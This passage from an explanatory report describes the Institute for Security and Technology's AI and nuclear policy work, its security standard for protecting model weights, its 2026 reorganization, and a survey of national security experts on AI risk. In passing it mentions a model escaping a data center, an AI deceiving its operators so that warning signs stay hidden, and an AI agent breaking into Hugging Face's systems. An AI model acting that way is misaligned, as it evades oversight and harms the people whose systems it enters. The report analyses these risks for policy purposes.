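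IST chose 26 people from more than 100 applicants for the first group. *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) reports that they came from the US military, civilian agencies, national laboratories and elsewhere. They included people from the Joint Staff, the Department of Homeland Security and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The participants spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area. Afterward, *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026) called for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn more about each other's fields.

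In December 2026, IST invited applications for a second group, with a deadline of January 8, 2027. IST's *Call for Applications* (2026) describes the long-term aim as a global network of people who can turn developments in AI into policy. It is too early to judge whether the training has changed any decisions.

### The Security Level 5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force dealt with the danger that a foreign state might steal or tamper with the most advanced AI models. Its name comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a research organization, on protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards.

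RAND identified 38 ways to attack an AI company and proposed five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and each higher level should stop a more capable attacker. Level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND concluded that no organization had reached Level 5 or could reach it with existing tools and practices.

Lisa Thiergart, a former research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, led the task force with Reiner. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported it. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), Thiergart described a group of about 40 people who had been working quietly. By the end of the year, more than 100 people had taken part, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators.

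The task force wanted American AI labs to be able to reach Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to do so, but did not ask them to adopt it at once. Some of the preparation, such as constructing secure buildings and obtaining suitable hardware, would take years, so a lab that waited for an emergency would be too late. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also warned that, without a change of course, AI would probably be able to automate much of AI research before any lab reached Level 5.

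At the end of 2025 the task force completed version 0.1 of a security standard. It contains 43 controls, or security requirements, in 10 families, and covers networks, buildings, computers, staff and suppliers. The standard is based on a catalog of controls from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, adapted for AI companies. It concentrates on investments that labs would have to begin soon to have the option of reaching Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force also proposed a system of clearances for AI company employees.

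IST argues that the same measures could help contain an AI system that people struggle to control. A data center that is hard to break into may also be hard for a model to get out of, for instance if it has few connections to outside networks. But strong security would not stop a model from doing harm through access its operators gave it. The standard is an early draft, and IST's annual report does not name any company that has committed to it.

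It is unclear whether the task force still belongs to IST. In May 2026 IST called it a project within its nonprofit organization, and IST's *Team* page listed Thiergart and several colleagues as staff. IST did not mention the task force when it announced its two centers that September. By November 16, IST's *Current Projects* page did not list it among either current or past projects.

*Lisa Thiergart*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, calls Thiergart the chief executive of Security Level 5, "an AI Security Tech Lab she founded", and lists her IST job as a previous one. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* adds that the team plans to build a prototype Level 5 data center with AI companies this year. In September 2026, the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* still listed her as a senior director at IST, though that profile may have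 been out of date.

The task force has probably become a separate organization or is becoming one. IST wrote in its annual report that it "incubated" the task force, which would fit a separation, but neither group appears to have announced one.

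## Leadership and the change to centers in 2026

The SL5 Task Force's status became unclear while IST was reorganizing the rest of its work. In September 2026 IST launched two centers, one of which took over the Innovation and Catastrophic Risk pillar's other three current projects.

### Who ran the pillar

The pillar had no publicly named head in its last months. In spring 2026, *IST Innovation and Catastrophic Risks Experts* listed eight people, none of whose titles referred to the pillar. Future of Digital Security had a senior vice president, but it is unclear whether this pillar ever had one.

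Two of the eight were executives: Philip Reiner, the chief executive, and Steven M. Kelly, then chief trust officer. Four worked on nuclear policy, with titles ranging from associate to director, the title held by Sylvia Mishra. The others were Steven Burns, vice president for energy and national security, and Peter Henderson, a technical advisor on machine learning and American NC3. Reiner was the only person from the SL5 Task Force on the list, which is consistent with the program being mainly a nuclear policy team that also had other projects.

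Reiner and Mishra probably ran most of the pillar in practice, because one or the other led or co-wrote the State Department study, AI-NC3 and the SL5 Task Force's work.

By June 2026 Kelly had become President, Technology and Strategic Stability, the title given in *IST Artificial Intelligence Experts*. IST did not announce the centers until three months later, so it had apparently settled part of the plan by early summer.

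Kelly, the new president, spent nearly 22 years in the FBI's cyber program and later served as senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology on the National Security Council staff, according to IST's *Steven M. Kelly*. At IST, Kelly had guided the AI Risk Reduction Initiative, which was outside the pillar. The nuclear staff's new leader therefore knew government and AI policy well but had not made a career in nuclear strategy. Kelly can draw on advisors who have, such as Rebecca Hersman, now a distinguished senior fellow at IST.

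### The two centers

IST announced the reorganization on September 10, 2026, citing a quickly changing security landscape and its own growth. It expected the centers to bring more "momentum, harmonization, and investment" to areas where it already had a record. The mention of investment suggests that fundraising was part of the purpose, since a named center with its own president is easier to present to a large donor than a loose group of projects.

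Kelly became president of the Perry-Shultz Center for Technology and Strategic Stability. The center is named after William Perry and George Shultz, the former cabinet secretaries who had inspired IST's co-founders. In a statement for the launch, Perry said that he still feared nuclear danger most, but that the technologies that threaten or protect stability keep changing.

Nicholas Leiserson became president of the Center for Advancing Cybersecurity, which took on IST's projects on ransomware, the security of schools, and the protection of water systems and hospitals. Leiserson had been an assistant national cyber director at the White House and had worked for Jim Langevin, a congressman known for work on cybersecurity. Megan Stifel, previously chief strategy officer, became chief operating officer, responsible for keeping the whole organization aligned.

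The table shows where the pillar's four current projects and three AI projects from the other pillars went. The new locations come from the IST website menu in October 2026, as shown on IST's *Strategic Stability and Emerging Technologies* (2026).

| Project | Pillar until 2026 | Place in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CATALINK | Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | Perry-Shultz Center |
| AI-NC3 | Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | Perry-Shultz Center |
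| AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator | Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | Perry-Shultz Center |
| SL5 Task Force | Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | Not listed |
| AI Risk Reduction Initiative | Future of Digital Security | Artificial Intelligence |
| AI Risk Barometer | Future of Digital Security | Artificial Intelligence |
| AI Chip Export Control Initiative | Geopolitics of Technology | Artificial Intelligence |

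The Perry-Shultz Center also absorbed two lines of work on China. One, the Strategic Balancing Initiative, brings together people from Silicon Valley and Washington to work on technological and industrial competition between the United States and China. The other is what IST calls "bridgebuilding" with Chinese counterparts on the risks of the most advanced AI. IST has published little about these contacts. They could matter to the nuclear projects, because many of IST's proposals since 2023 would need Chinese cooperation.

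The project lists imply that the center succeeded the pillar, although IST's announcement of the center did not mention the pillar. The web address of IST's *Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability* also implies this, because it is in the section of the site that IST had used for pillars and their projects. IST seems to have stopped using the pillars without formally ending them. In a report published on September 2, it still described its work as "three analytical pillars", including Innovation and Catastrophic Risk. By late November, it was describing "three portfolios" instead: the two centers and Artificial Intelligence.

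The pillar was supposed to cover existential threats from technology, whatever their source, while the center focuses on stability among states. This focus suits the center's nuclear projects better and clearly includes the work on China. The Artificial Intelligence portfolio now covers threats that do not begin with a conflict between states, such as people losing control of an AI system.

### The Artificial Intelligence portfolio

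This portfolio has no president. In December 2026, IST's *Our Team* listed Reiner, Stifel, Kelly and Leiserson as its four leaders. Two directors run the main AI projects. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, director for AI security policy, leads the AI Risk Reduction Initiative and the AI Risk Barometer. Krystal Jackson, director for AI security research, leads the work on recursive self-improvement. Reiner is on the project teams for both the risk reduction and self-improvement initiatives. He may oversee the portfolio directly, but IST does not name a head.

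After its early work on access to AI models, the AI Risk Reduction Initiative published a report proposing measures against malicious use at each stage of a model's development and use. In 2025 the initiative brought together more than 30 people from AI companies, government and research institutions, and focused more on loss of control.

For that problem, IST borrowed a method called indications and warning from intelligence agencies. Analysts decide in advance which observable events would suggest that an attack was coming, and then watch for them. IST wants a similar list of signs that people are losing control of an AI system. The method depends on those signs appearing early enough to act on, which is far from certain. An AI system that deceived its operators might show few of them. A long list of weak signs could also produce many false alarms, as missile early-warning systems did.

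The initiative ran two crisis exercises in 2025 for policymakers and company representatives, with scenarios that included a possible loss of control over a model. It also contributed to an AI governance plan from the Paris Peace Forum and sent comments to the US government on its AI Action Plan.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also claims more direct influence. In its 2025 annual report, IST wrote that its work had inspired Anthropic to launch a tracker in its Transparency Hub, and that South Korea's AI Safety Institute was using IST's frameworks to develop a map of AI risks. It also quoted an unnamed leader at an AI lab who said one exercise had a "profound influence" on the lab's research. IST offered no statement from Anthropic or the Korean institute to support the first two claims, and nobody can check the third without knowing which lab it was. In the same report,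 Broderick McDonald, a researcher at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, praised the loss-of-control work by name. His praise is an outside opinion of the work's quality that IST chose to print, and it does not show that the work changed what anyone did.

### Recursive self-improvement and multi-agent systems

On August 11, 2026, IST announced a project on recursive self-improvement, with an initial grant of $875,000 and the Future of Life Institute as its partner. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines the term as a loop in which an AI system improves its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then makes further improvements.

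IST argues that AI companies already automate parts of this process, and that nobody has agreed on what should trigger closer monitoring or a pause in development. The project is meant to propose such thresholds, and procedures for developers and governments to follow when a system crosses one. Jackson came to IST from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, where her research included setting thresholds for advanced AI.

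*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains two views of how recursive self-improvement would happen. IST expects many small improvements to accumulate, with no single breakthrough. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute expects self-improvement to "compress years of AI development into days". Both could be true at different stages, but they create different problems for the project. If progress is gradual, developers will find it hard to agree on when to stop. If it becomes very fast, a procedure that requires officials to meet and consult may take longer than the improvement itself.

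The portfolio also covers multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents interact. A group may behave in ways that tests of each agent alone did not reveal. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the project as evaluating, monitoring and planning for these risks. It held a workshop in September 2025 on how AI agents affect people's ability to make their own choices, and has published on the cybersecurity risks of agents.

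### The AI Risk Barometer

The portfolio's largest published result so far is a survey of national security specialists. IST started the AI Risk Barometer on October 14, 2025, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, to learn how these specialists judge the benefits and dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on September 2, 2026. Two of its four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events and helped design the questions.

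IST sent 350 invitations through its professional contacts and the suggestions of people who took part, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15. They received $150 each. Of the 111, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. Everyone answered questions about their background, AI timelines and risks, warfare, and policy. There were further sections for specialists in cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. The main results were:

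- **Threats:** 72% put deliberate misuse of AI by adversaries among the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, and 51% put automated disinformation there.
- **Timelines:** The median respondent's best guess for AGI-like systems was 2032, and 2040 was the date by which that respondent was 90% confident they would exist. Respondents expected superintelligence about five years after AGI.
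- **Loss of control:** The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.
- **Catastrophe:** 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, which the survey defined as at least 10 million deaths.
- **Nuclear weapons:** 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not control NC3 autonomously.
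- **Preparedness:** 59% named slow response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats.

The estimates for loss of control and catastrophe are hard to reconcile. A typical respondent saw a one-in-three chance of AI escaping human control within a decade, but most put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 5%. They may have expected most losses of control to have limited effects, or they may have understood the questions differently. The very wide range of answers on loss of control suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

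IST's publicity overstated the loss-of-control result. The median estimate of the event's probability was 33%, so a typical respondent thought it more likely not to happen. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported instead that 33% of respondents expected it to happen. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

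In the most quoted finding, 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for American leadership in AI. This includes people whose estimate matched their limit, so it does not show that 61% considered the risk too high. Since most estimates were below 5%, it does suggest that many respondents would accept only a very small risk.

The respondents were not a random sample, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. In the report's foreword, Reiner and retired general Jack Shanahan wrote that the sample size was designed to avoid bias in either direction, but a larger sample drawn from the same contacts would have the same bias. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, hosts a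 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Forecasting Research Institute's involvement and the detailed account of the methods make the survey easier to trust, but it is best read as the views of officials and experts who already follow AI closely.

Those views are still useful because such people are hard to reach and some of them make the decisions. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed a security incident in which an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Respondents might well have been more worried if surveyed in August.

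The 42 respondents who completed the nuclear section gave the answers most relevant to the old pillar's subject. Half found the integration of AI into NC3 concerning and 21% viewed it positively, according to IST's online summary of the survey. The dangers they chose most often were mistaken or ambiguous warnings produced with AI and people trusting a machine too readily when time is short. Participants in the State Department study had similar fears in 2023. In the survey, 72% supported confidence-building measures specific to AI, which IST has recommended since that study.

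Geller (2026), in *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*, called the survey a "high-quality snapshot" of the thinking behind AI policy debates and emphasized respondents' concern that the government relies on AI companies for expertise. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, led with the survey's estimates on loss of control.

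### Money and the choice of projects

IST's annual report gives two totals for 2025, $9,681,574 and $5,684,776, which are probably income and spending respectively. Even the smaller figure is more than eight times IST's 2020 revenue, so growth is a plausible reason for the reorganization. If the larger figure is income, IST took in almost $4 million more than it spent. Multiyear grants could explain much of the difference, because American nonprofits often record a whole grant in the year a donor commits to it. In June 2025, for instance, craigslist founder Craig Newmark announced $3.2 million over two years for IST's work to protect hospitals and water systems.

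IST's donors in 2025 included foundations such as Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Hewlett Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the German and Swiss foreign ministries. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon Web Services, which all have a commercial interest in AI policy, also gave money. Eric Grosse, who proposed CATALINK, contributed through a family donor fund. IST does not say how much each donor gave, and some donors were anonymous.

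Much of the agenda depends on grants for particular projects. Each of the pillar's four projects in 2026 had an outside funder, and the Future of Life Institute supported both the Barometer and the work on recursive self-improvement. IST has a policy on intellectual independence, so donors do not necessarily decide its conclusions, and it may seek donors for projects it already wants to do. But a subject without a willing donor is less likely to become a project, which may be one reason the pillar never had a project on biological threats despite its broad remit.

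Grants also affect how long a project lasts. Longview has renewed its support for AI-NC3 once. German and Swiss support for CATALINK runs through 2027, after which the Perry-Shultz Center will need a renewal or another sponsor to continue the project.
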